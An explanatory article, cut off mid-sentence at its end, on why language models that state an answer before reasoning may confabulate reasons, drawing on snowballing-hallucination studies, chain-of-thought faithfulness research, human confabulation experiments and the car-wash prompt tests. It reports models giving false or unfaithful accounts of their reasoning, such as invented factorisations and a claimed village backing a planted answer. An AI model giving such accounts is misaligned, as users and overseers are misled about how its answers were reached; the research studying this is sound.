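# Why language models asked directly for a solution may invent reasons for it, and how retrieved facts help

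## What does it mean for a model to make up its reasons, or to be grounded in facts?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When people ask a chatbot for a recommendation, it usually names a choice and gives reasons for it. Some of those reasons are false, and others are true but had nothing to do with how the model arrived at the choice. A common remedy is to give the model relevant documents before asking for the recommendation.

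Suppose a user with a garden on heavy clay asks for one hedging plant that will hide the road all year. The chatbot replies, "Plant hornbeam, because it is evergreen, copes well with heavy clay, and is native to southern England." The chatbot may have compared several hedges and picked the best, as the advice suggests. Or it may have produced "hornbeam" first, because the word appears so often in writing about hedges and clay, and then added reasons because recommendations normally have some. Either process could produce the same sentence, so a reader cannot tell from the text which one did. The order of the words doesn't help, since a careful gardener might also state the conclusion first.

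### Writing one token at a time

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. Everything the model can read at that moment is its context, which includes its own earlier output as well as the user's question. For a question *c* and a reply made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole reply is

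P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *c*) = P(*y*₁ | *c*) × P(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on everything to its left. By the time the model reaches "because", the word "hornbeam" is part of the input, just as the user's clay soil is. The model then produces a likely continuation of a text that already recommends hornbeam, and such texts usually go on to list hornbeam's merits. Ordinary generation doesn't delete words, so if the choice was poor, the model can only retract it later in the text.

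The choice still came from computation inside the model, which passes the context through a stack of processing layers before each token. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these internal workings, collects evidence that the layers can carry out several steps of inference without any of them appearing in the text. Early layers identify an intermediate fact and later ones use it, although the number of layers limits how many steps will fit. The survey also describes shortcuts, where a model jumps from the subject of a question to an associated answer without forming the intermediate fact. In one line of work it covers, performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the shortcuts were gone. So the model might have chosen "hornbeam" through a real but unwritten comparison, or only because it associates the name with clay and hedges.

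A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its final answer. The model reads its own output, so it can use the written steps as scratch paper. Pan and colleagues describe components called iteration heads, which look back at the token for "Step 4" to write "Step 5". With a chain of thought, the hedge reply would start with the user's requirements and go through some candidates before naming a plant. Only experiments can show whether those written steps determine the choice.

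The hornbeam reply is a closed-book answer, meaning that it comes from the model's training alone, without documents or search. Grounding means placing source material in the context and basing the answer on it. If a nursery's catalogue page describing hornbeam as deciduous appeared above the user's question, the word "evergreen" would contradict it, which ought to make the model less likely to write that word. Retrieval-augmented generation automates this by searching for suitable passages and adding them to the context before the model writes its answer. Adding the page is easier than getting the model to use it. The model may still answer from its training, in which case the answer isn't grounded even though the source is in the context.

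### Three different faults

People often use "hallucination" or "making things up" for several problems at once. The hornbeam reply has room for three:

- A reason can be false. Hornbeam isn't evergreen (a clipped hedge keeps many of its dead brown leaves over winter, which is probably where the confusion would come from).
- A reason can be true but have had no influence on the answer. Hornbeam does cope with clay, but the model might have recommended it for sand as well.
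- A reason can be true and still not support the conclusion. Hornbeam is native to southern England, which has no bearing on whether it hides a road in January.

A reader can catch a false reason by checking a gardening book, and an irrelevant one by thinking about it briefly. A reason that didn't influence the answer is harder to catch, because it can be both true and relevant. Someone has to change "clay" to "sand" in the question, ask again several times, and see whether the recommendation changes. Even then, the result needs careful interpretation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a written explanation of the square root of 144. The model still answered 12. The paper notes that models often have several internal routes to one answer, so another route can take over when a test blocks the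 first. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model did not need the stated reason, but not that the reason played no part.

Models sometimes give plainly false reasons, which can be quite elaborate. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), researchers gave models misleading answers to factual questions and examined the reasoning whenever a model followed one. For a question about The Hague, the planted answer was Douglas County. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, wrote that it had found a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska, but there is no such village. An automatic check flagged claims of independent knowledge like this in 15.2% of the cases where Llama followed the planted answer, and in 3.6% to 6.2% for the seven other model set-ups. Manual review showed that about 40% of the flagged cases were innocent, so these rates are too high. The corrected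 figure for Llama is about 9%.

The best-known example of a sound explanation that leaves out what happened involves simple addition. Barez and colleagues discuss interpretability research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the model, some components did the addition while others worked like a lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method that schoolchildren learn, adding the digits and carrying the one. That is a valid way to add 36 and 59, but the description leaves out the lookup table.

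Researchers call stated reasoning faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer. Barez and colleagues require that the stated steps matter to the answer, that the answer depend on them, that the account leave out no critical cause, and that the reasoning be logically sound. The last requirement fits badly with the others because, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, a model can reason wrongly and report its wrong reasoning accurately. It seems better to treat soundness separately and use "faithful" only for the match between the account and the process.

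A stated reason can therefore be true or faithful without being both. If training left the model with a strong link between hornbeam and "evergreen", and that link tipped the recommendation, then "because it is evergreen" faithfully reports a false belief-like association. The remark about clay may be true but unfaithful. A catalogue page in the context can correct the claim about leaves, but it doesn't guarantee that the corrected claim drives the recommendation.

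A confabulated reason is a false or unsupported statement that a model gives, without any sign of doubt, as grounds for its answer. Post-hoc rationalisation means writing reasons for an answer that was already chosen, and those reasons may well be true.

### The human studies behind the vocabulary

The terms "confabulation" and "grounding" both come from the study of people. Neurologists use "confabulation" for patients with certain brain lesions who give plausible but false explanations of their own behaviour. These patients aren't lying, because they believe what they say, a point that *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) stresses in comparing them with language models.

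Healthy people do something similar. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to judge which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked. In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for instance, a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pair doubled the frequency of the expected word (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs and instead gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide". Such reasons may have been true, but they can't explain the doubling.

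Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions using a general theory of what would plausibly cause a choice, and are right when the theory happens to fit. They admitted choosing situations where they expected people to go wrong, so we can't infer much from their studies about how often this happens in ordinary life.

A more dramatic case comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In one experiment, which the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), a patient's right hemisphere was shown a snow scene and the left, which controls speech, a bird's foot. The patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. When asked why, the patient said the shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed, an explanation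 based on what the left hemisphere had seen. Gazzaniga calls the capacity that produces such stories the interpreter. The evidence comes from few patients, who differ from one another, and de Haan, Corballis and colleagues caution in *Split-Brain* (2020) that the operation does not separate the hemispheres completely.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect false reports in individual people. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in only 13% of 354 such trials, and in at most 26% by any measure. Their explanations for choices they had never made were as detailed and confident as those for real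 ones, and some people praised features that only the swapped-in face had. Failing to notice such a swap, and still giving reasons for the choice, is called choice blindness.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020) gives the account of rationalisation closest to the machine case. In this account, people who rationalise act first and then make up beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, whereas people who act rationally use their beliefs and desires to work out what to do. Cushman thinks rationalisation is often useful. For example, an infant might back away from a ledge by instinct and then conclude that it did so because it believed heights are dangerous. The infant is wrong about why it moved, but has still learned that heights are dangerous.

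The sceptical view of how well people know their own reasons has serious critics. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each one. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that a statistical model recovered from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. The reports were also more accurate than the estimates of observers who had seen all the same choices, which suggests that people weren't simply inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. In philosophy, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that readers of the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself,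 and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

### How far the comparison with models goes

The human studies do support the warning that a model's fluent, confident reason is poor evidence of where its answer came from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the choice-blindness experiments could expose a false report because the researchers had their own record of the original choice. Researchers who study models can get comparable evidence by changing one detail of the question, or by examining the model's internal activity, which is much harder to do with a person.

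Explanations that models give after a mistake fit this pattern. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers had six models guess authors' ages, revealed the true ages and asked each model to explain its reasoning. Of 114 explanations from the model DeepSeek V4, 108 opened by thanking the user and 68 mentioned stereotyping. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as a genre of plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its guess. That seems reasonable, though a formulaic explanation can still happen to be correct.

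The studies don't justify attributing human psychology to a model. Psychologists explain much human rationalisation by the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs clash, and next-token prediction doesn't require any such discomfort. Barez and colleagues draw some of the same parallels but warn against reading human cognition into them. People also miss a swapped photograph in most trials, but that rate can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot invents a reason.

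Even an experiment copied from human research may measure something different in language models. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapted choice blindness to fifteen language models. Each model picked one of two responses, and the next message said it had picked the other. But the models could reread their real choice, which stayed in their context, while Johansson's participants had only their memory.

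Two claims about language models need their own evidence: that asking directly for a solution makes them more likely to invent reasons, and that supplying facts before the request makes invented reasons less common.

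## What happens when a model states its answer before its reasons?

An answer-first response states its conclusion before its reasons, as the hornbeam reply did. People and chatbots often answer yes-or-no questions this way. This is risky when a question takes several steps to work out, because the model has to choose "Yes" or "No" before it has written any of them. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, examined what a model writes next when that first word is wrong. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which ran ChatGPT at the time. Both models have long been superseded, so the rates describe models from 2023. The study's design is still useful because it distinguishes false claims caused by ignorance from those caused by an earlier mistake.

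### Primes, senators and flights

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 questions. One set asks whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and every number in it is. Another asks whether the United States ever had a senator who represented a certain state and had studied at a certain college, and the answer is always no. The flight questions list twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and ask whether any series of flights leads from one city to another, and the answer is again always no. Because each set has only one right answer, a model that answers wrongly has to make a specific false claim to support its answer, by naming factors of a prime number, a senator who fits the description, or a route between the cities.

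Zhang and colleagues expected mistakes because these models do a limited amount of computation for each token. According to theoretical work they cite, such a model can't solve route-finding or primality problems above a certain size in a single step, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The theory doesn't establish whether a five-digit number or a list of twelve flights exceeds that size, so it makes mistakes plausible here but doesn't prove that they must happen.

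The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's responses and 98.40% of GPT-3.5's. Many of the other responses gave an answer within a few words. GPT-4 got 16.6% of the questions right and GPT-3.5 got 39.87%, while random guessing would have scored about 50%.

A score below chance means that the models leaned towards the wrong answer. This makes sense for primes, because only about one in nine numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, so "No" is a good guess for a model that has no room to calculate. But because every question in a set had the same right answer, we can't infer from these scores how accurate either model would have been on an ordinary mix of questions.

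Whenever either model gave a wrong answer, it went on to justify it. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which is 9685. The product couldn't be 9677, because an odd number times 745 always ends in 5. Other false factorisations were also close. GPT-4 broke 10733 into 3 × 3577, which is 10731, and 9791 into 13 × 751, which is 9763. Each of these confabulated reasons looks like the result of a calculation, and GPT-4 gave no sign of doubt about any of them.

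### The same claims in a fresh session

To test whether GPT-4 was simply bad at arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues took the false claim from each wrong response and asked the same model about it in a new session, without the earlier answer in the context. When they asked whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said it wasn't. Overall, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and GPT-3.5 rejected 67%. The conference version of the paper (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) added LLaMA2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, which rejected 94%.

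When a model states its answer before its reasons, an early mistake can lead it to make further false claims that it would reject if asked about them separately. "How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" calls this snowballing and suggests that the model is keeping its explanation consistent with the answer already in its context.

Two of the senator questions show the difference between snowballing and ignorance. GPT-4 answered that a New Hampshire senator had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. In a new session it gave Hale's college as Bowdoin, so the researchers counted the original claim as snowballed. GPT-4 also answered that a North Carolina senator had attended Dartmouth College, and named Willis Smith. Smith never went to Dartmouth, but GPT-4 repeated the claim in a new session and added a graduation year, 1917. It apparently had that fact wrong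 all along, and the researchers left such cases out of the snowballing count.

The table gives the counts for the ordinary prompt and for a second prompt that asked the models to reason step by step.

| Model and question set | Wrong answers out of 500 | False claims rejected in a new session | Wrong answers with step-by-step prompt | Of those, with a snowballed claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, primes | 339 | 125 | 2 | 0 |
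| GPT-3.5, senators | 153 | 98 | 0 | – |
| GPT-3.5, flights | 410 | 396 | 139 | 123 |
| GPT-4, primes | 374 | 346 | 37 | 35 |
| GPT-4, senators | 435 | 323 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4, flights | 442 | 417 | 21 | 20 |

The rates behind these averages vary widely. GPT-3.5 rejected 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factors. The flight check was easier because the new session supplied the flight list again, so the model only had to read it. The published average for GPT-3.5 is also slightly too high. The paper gives 68.6% for the senator claims, but 98 out of 153 is 64%, which lowers the average to about 66%.

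A more serious worry about the checks is that a model could catch a false claim only by answering "No", so a model that tended to say "No" to any question of the form "Is 9791 divisible by 13?" would look well informed. GPT-3.5's poor result on factors suggests that it had no such tendency. For GPT-4, a few checks using true factors would show whether it did. The flight results are harder to explain this way, because the evidence against the claim was in the context both times, and GPT-4 still invented 417 flights or connections that it later rejected.

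### Snowballing within the steps

Zhang and colleagues then added "Let's think step by step" to each question, which led the models to write their reasoning before the answer. GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 1,251 to 58 across the three sets, and GPT-3.5's fell from 902 to 141. Neither model got any senator questions wrong.

With the step-by-step prompt, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it rejected in a new session. Zhang and colleagues stress this percentage, but it is a share of a much smaller total than with the ordinary prompt. The number of responses with snowballed claims fell from 1,086 to 55 for GPT-4 and from 619 to 123 for GPT-3.5.

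In one of these responses, GPT-3.5 was tracing a route and wrote that three flights left city E, when the list had only two. In the next step it chose the flight that didn't exist. When asked separately, it could tell that there was no such flight. This mistake came during the reasoning rather than in an opening "Yes" or "No", but the later text built on it in the same way. The researchers also saw some correct answers that rested on invalid steps.

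Changing how the program picks each token made little difference. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice more random, to 0.9 reduced GPT-4's error rate only from 83.4% to 81.7%. The 2024 version reports that snowballing also occurred with beam search, which develops several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable. GPT-4 only occasionally identified its first answer as wrong and revised it.

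### Walk or drive to the car wash?

People ask chatbots for advice more often than for facts, such as whether a number is prime. In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, although the user would need to bring the car to have it washed.

Opper, a company that sells access to many models, asked 53 of them the question ten times each. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that only five chose driving every time and 33 never did. Of the 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose driving. The models' usual reasons for walking were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Perplexity's model Sonar at first recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food uses energy. In ten further runs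 it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time, so the argument can't be what decided its answer.

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested which instructions would correct the mistake. Jo is an independent researcher who develops InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. The experiment set the distance at 100 metres and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six system prompts, which are instructions that a model reads before the user's message. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

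| Model | What the system prompt contained | Recommended driving |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and personal profile | 6 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and STAR steps | 17 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role, STAR steps and profile | 19 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role, STAR steps, profile and simulated retrieved text | 20 of 20 |
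| Sonnet 4.6 | Role and STAR steps | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | InterviewMate's full prompt, with a profile aimed at a job at Anthropic | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | InterviewMate's full prompt, with its default profile | 6 of 20 |

STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result) is a scheme that job candidates use to organise their answers. The prompt told Claude to go through the four steps, which include stating what needs to be accomplished. The Task line was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes and about the person in the three failures. Jo concludes that STAR works by making Claude write down the goal before it recommends anything, and that the rest of the response then follows from that goal.

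That is a reasonable reading, but the STAR prompt changed two things at once, putting the reasoning first and asking directly about the goal. Jo didn't test a prompt that asked for the same four steps after the recommendation, which would have shown how much the order mattered.

Jo's profile result, in which Claude succeeded only six times out of 20, is a poor guide to how well a relevant document would correct a false claim. The profile included the user's name, Sarah, her location, and the facts that she was at home and her 2022 Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. Most people would have assumed from the question that she and her car were at home. The profile didn't state that the car had to be at the car wash, so Claude still had to infer that. The result shows how often it did so once the car's position was spelled out. The nursery's catalogue page, by contrast, directly contradicts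 a false claim.

The profile still seemed to help a little. Chance would not easily produce a gap of six successes to none (p = 0.02 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts), and the gap between 17 and six is clearer still (p = 0.001). Jo also attributes a gain of ten percentage points to adding the profile to STAR, and the last five points to simulated retrieved text saying that the car needed a wash after a road trip. Those gains amount to two trials and one trial, too few to distinguish from chance.

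### Reasons for walking

Jo sorted the failed responses into three rough groups. About 70% treated the question as one about distance and said that 100 metres was a minute or two on foot. About 20% added other benefits, such as saving fuel. The remaining 10% acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash and recommended walking anyway. One of these told the user to drive the car through the wash bay on arrival, as if the car would already be there.

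Most of these reasons are true. A walk of 100 metres does take a minute or two and save fuel. But like the remark that hornbeam is native, they don't support the recommendation. A fact-checker might find nothing to correct in such a response, whereas one check would reveal the error in 13 × 745. The advice about the wash bay, however, makes a false assumption about where the car will be.

After each failure Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Claude then changed its recommendation in 95% of cases with no system prompt, and in every case with only the adviser role. So Claude could easily make the connection, as GPT-4 could with its factors. But the question is a strong hint, and Jo admits that a neutral question like "Are you sure?" would have been a better test.

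Claude corrected only two of its three failures under STAR and didn't correct its one failure under STAR with the profile. Jo suggests that a structured argument for the wrong answer is harder to retract than a loose one, but the evidence for this is only four responses.

### A long prompt that seemed to put the answer first

The follow-up began after InterviewMate, which had once answered the question correctly, started recommending walking. The STAR prompt in Jo's experiment was about ten lines long, while InterviewMate's prompt had grown to more than 60. It still contained the same four STAR steps, surrounded by rules about style, length and the use of exact figures. As the table shows, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every trial right with the short prompt, but 0 of 20 or 6 of 20 with the long one.

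Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics, not generalities", which supposedly made Claude give its recommendation before going through the STAR steps. The best evidence comes from a separate manual test of the 50-metre version of the question, with the short STAR prompt included word for word in the profile. Claude's response began "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the four steps and, under Action, proposed walking over first "to confirm" and then driving the car to the wash. After that it explained that the car had to be driven there because the car was what needed washing, and it ended by telling the user to drive.

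Jo describes the steps in this response as post-hoc rationalisation of a settled conclusion. That fits the odd proposal to walk over first, which includes "Walk" in a plan that doesn't need it. It doesn't fit the ending, where Claude's reasoning leads it to abandon its first answer. By contrast, GPT-4 usually defended its wrong "No" to the end. The harm is to a user who reads only the first line or acts on it before the rest appears.

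Answering first may not explain the whole drop. The prompt template, which Jo prints in full, contains no explicit instruction to state the conclusion first. Its instruction to "lead with specifics" could just as well mean "use concrete examples". Claude was also told to play a candidate in a job interview and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. Any of these instructions could have lowered the score.

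Both versions of the long prompt also included the "Lead with specifics" line, but one scored 0 of 20 and the other 6 of 20. They differed only in the profile, which here was a job candidate's career history, unrelated to Sarah or her Honda. Jo thinks the Anthropic profile may have pushed Claude further into the interview role, but the experiment can't confirm this. According to Jo's automatic scoring, only two of the six correct recommendations also mentioned that the car had to be there.

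The perfect score with the short prompt doesn't establish that STAR helped. Jo didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, and the newer model might have answered correctly without STAR.

Both studies use one question, models from one company and, apart from the 100-trial check, 20 trials per condition. One person designed, ran and scored them. Jo's choice of temperature in the follow-up switched off extended thinking, a mode in which Claude writes out its reasoning before the visible reply. With that mode on, even a reply beginning "Short answer: Walk" would come after some reasoning, so the long prompt might do less damage. Jo has also withdrawn some earlier claims, reporting in the follow-up that InterviewMate's original correct answer could not be reproduced and probably had little to do with STAR.

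### Newer models

No study published by early December 2026 appears to repeat either experiment on current frontier models. The closest to a replication is Wang's forum post *The Car Wash Problem*, which lists the tested model, Qwen3-14B, as its first author. Wang reran five of Jo's six conditions, and the pattern reversed. Qwen got 15 of 20 right with no system prompt, 5 with the adviser role, 4 with STAR, 16 with the profile about Sarah, and all 20 with everything combined. Wang's test had the model's thinking mode switched on, unlike Jo's follow-up, and Qwen is a different and much smaller model than Claude, so the results don't show why the pattern changed. They do show that Jo's ranking of structure above facts isn't a general rule.

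*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a later paper on snowballing, asks a somewhat different question, which is whether false claims tend to follow one another in long factual answers from open models. In the Qwen3 family, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in a model about thirteen times its size. Between those two models, the chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% to 29%. These figures imply that the chance of a false claim after another false one also fell, from about 80% to about 50%. Errors therefore cluster more in the larger models but are still less common than in the small ones, despite what the paper's title suggests. Part of the clustering may come from difficult topics, where a model gets many things wrong, although the pattern held when Chakrabarti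 looked only at answers that mixed true and false claims.

*PHRBench* (2026) tests whether models recover from a mistake that someone else put in their context. The researchers gave 18 models science and programming questions with either a true or a false statement added. Accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with the false statement, and 16.9 points lower for GPT-5.2. Models rarely both corrected the false statement and reached the right answer. The test shows that newer models are still vulnerable to a false statement in their context, but not how models treat their own mistakes, since the researchers supplied the error.

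Some responses from newer models still mention a problem and then ignore it, as some of Jo's failed responses did. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests for help with impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and filled them with numbers to prompt calculation. The best of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. Depending on the model, between 13% and 44% of all responses recognised the problem and helped with the plan anyway. The researchers took such responses from four models and asked each model about the underlying fact on its own, much as Zhang and colleagues had done. All four answered more than 90% correctly. That is less surprising than GPT-4's 87%, because these responses had already mentioned the problem. Wu and colleagues selected questions that models tended to fail, so the failure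 rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

A correct recommendation can also mislead. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model might say "drive" because it has understood that the car must be there, or because it favours driving in general. To separate the two, they wrote 100 pairs of questions that differed in one small fact. In one pair, the user has to move either a couch, which needs a vehicle, or a lamp, which doesn't. All ten models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, needlessly chose the more laborious option in 12% to 39% of trials. Human raters did so in about 10%. The car wash scores are open to the same doubt, because Jo never asked a question to which "walk" was the right answer. However, all 100 responses in the follow-up's larger check mentioned that the car had to be there.

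GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time on questions like the car-wash one, where something has to be at the destination. Asking four of the models to think step by step barely changed their results on the pairs, but the required format put the choice on the first line of the reply, so any written reasoning may have come too late to help.

Li and colleagues also measured the first word of an answer directly. They gave seven open models the car wash question, followed it with "Final:", and compared the probabilities of the next word being "walk" or "drive":

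*s* = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. Six of the seven models had positive average scores, from 2.2 to 13.8, or odds from about nine to one up to about a million to one. The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs the car. In every model, the score changed with distance in much the same way for both trips, but it was lower for the car wash, by between 2.0 and 10.1. The need for the car therefore made "walk" less likely, but not by enough to change the six models' answer at short distances. They switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. If Claude chooses its first word in a similar way, it could open with "Walk" even though the reason for driving had already made that word less likely.

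## Why does the model defend a wrong answer instead of correcting it?

GPT-4 answered that 9677 isn't prime and offered 13 × 745 as proof. Both claims are wrong, but the errors have different causes. The opening "No" was probably a guess. The model then wrote the false factorisation while continuing a text that already began with "No".

### Answering first and reasoning first

Write *q* for the question, *a* for the answer and *r* for the reasons. The probability of getting a particular answer together with particular reasons splits in two ways:

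p(*a*, *r* | *q*) = p(*a* | *q*) × p(*r* | *q*, *a*) = p(*r* | *q*) × p(*a* | *q*, *r*)

The product in the middle describes an answer-first response, and the one on the right describes a chain of thought followed by an answer. The two are equal for an ideal model, whose probabilities are consistent whatever order it writes in. Such a model would be just as likely to give a particular answer either way, so asking for the reasons first wouldn't help.

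Suppose an ideal model is asked whether 9677 is prime. When it reasons first, it divides correctly nine times out of ten and concludes that 9677 is prime. The tenth time, it makes a mistake, writes a false factor and concludes that 9677 isn't prime. If the same model answered first, it would also say "No" one time in ten. It would then always give a false factor, because in this example no other reasoning ends in "No". So even an ideal model defends a wrong answer once it has written one, but it writes wrong answers no more often than it would by reasoning first.

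GPT-4 was a long way from this ideal, since it got 25% of the prime questions right when it answered first and 93% when it reasoned first. The trouble lies in p(*a* | *q*), the probability of the answer before any reasons exist. To get this right, the model would have to take account of every line of reasoning it might write and where each one would lead:

p(*a* | *q*) = Σᵣ p(*r* | *q*) × p(*a* | *q*, *r*)

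A model that reasons first writes out one line of reasoning and answers from it, so it doesn't need this sum. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) therefore uses one symbol for the sum and another for the probability a model gives when it answers without thinking.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, "ignoring computation", producing text word by word is statistically no more significant for a model than for a human speaker. This is compatible with the explanation above because their remark sets computation aside, and computation is what an answer-first model lacks.

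Diffusion language models start with blank positions and can fill them in various orders, so researchers can calculate the probability of one fixed text in several ways. An ideal model would give the same probability every time. In *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026), the results for a model called LLaDA-2.1-mini differed by about 0.5 natural-log units per token, depending on the order. That is a factor of about 1.65 per token, or about 22,000 for a text of 20 tokens.

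*Thinking Out of Order* (2026) used the same kind of model in a more practical test, which asked models to put either the reasoning or the answer first. Ordinary left-to-right models became significantly less accurate when the answer came first. Diffusion models mostly kept their accuracy, though their advantage weakened in some cases. A diffusion model can leave the answer's position blank while it fills in the reasons below. This suggests that choosing an answer early harms accuracy much more than placing it first on the page.

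### Two conditions for snowballing

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing when a question leads the model to state its answer before explaining it and the model can't work out that answer in the single step that produces the first word.

Their argument for the second property is that each token gets only one pass through a fixed number of layers. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to wait for a later layer. Tracing a route requires such dependent steps, because the flights to check next depend on which cities the earlier flights reach. If the list of flights is long enough, tracing the route takes more dependent steps than the model has layers.

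Zhang and colleagues cite theory showing that any problem such a model can solve in one pass belongs to TC⁰, a class of problems suited to parallel calculation. Route-finding belongs to this class only if every problem a computer can solve with very little memory does too, which most theorists doubt. The model can overcome this limit by writing out its steps, because it makes another pass for each new token.

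The argument is weaker for primes. A one-pass method for testing them would mean computers could test primes with very little memory, which nobody has proved or ruled out. The argument doesn't cover the senator questions, which require a search through many people but have no obvious chain of dependent steps. GPT-4 still got 87% of them wrong. The car wash question takes only one inference, that the car has to be there.

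So a model can choose badly in one pass, even on a short problem, if a familiar association outweighs the fact that matters. It may recommend the wrong hedge because comparing a dozen hedges against a user's requirements takes more steps than one pass allows, or because the link between "hornbeam" and "clay" is strong enough to determine its choice.

### After the wrong word

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to continue a text consistently, so a model that has written "No" is more likely to give a reason supporting that answer than to retract it. They propose training models on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an apology and a correction, but didn't test this.

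Chakrabarti studied long factual answers from open models and measured how a model's uncertainty changes at a false claim, using entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is nearly certain. In Qwen3-8B, entropy averaged 0.57 shortly before the first false claim in an answer and rose to 1.39 at the claim's first token. It then fell to about 0.63, losing half of the rise in less than one token.

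Confabulated reasons may come without any sign of doubt partly because the model is uncertain only for a moment, while several tokens are still possible. After the program has picked one, the rest of the claim is easy to predict, whether or not it is true. To express doubt, the model would have to write a phrase such as "I'm not sure" before the false claim, or go back and question the claim afterwards.

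### Learning to answer at once

Base models are language models that have only learned to predict text. Companies turn them into chatbots by instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this training encourages models to answer before explaining, because people usually say "yes" or "no" before they explain.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) provides some support by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the same short factual questions. The tuned models began with the answer, while the base models wrote some filler first. That doesn't show that the tuned models learned a bad habit, since the questions called for short answers.

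Some models write out their reasoning even when asked for the answer alone. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) covers 29 open models and one commercial model. The researchers compared simply asking for the answer with a forced version, in which they wrote the opening of the answer box themselves and allowed at most 16 more tokens. When simply asked, models differed enough in how often they wrote out reasoning to change which ones seemed to benefit most from a chain of thought.

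### Scoring that rewards a guess

An answer-first model that can't work out the answer could abstain, which means saying that the question can't be answered from what is available. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns zero, so guessing is the better choice whenever *p* is above zero.

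A penalty for errors changes the sum. If each wrong answer costs *L* points, a guess earns

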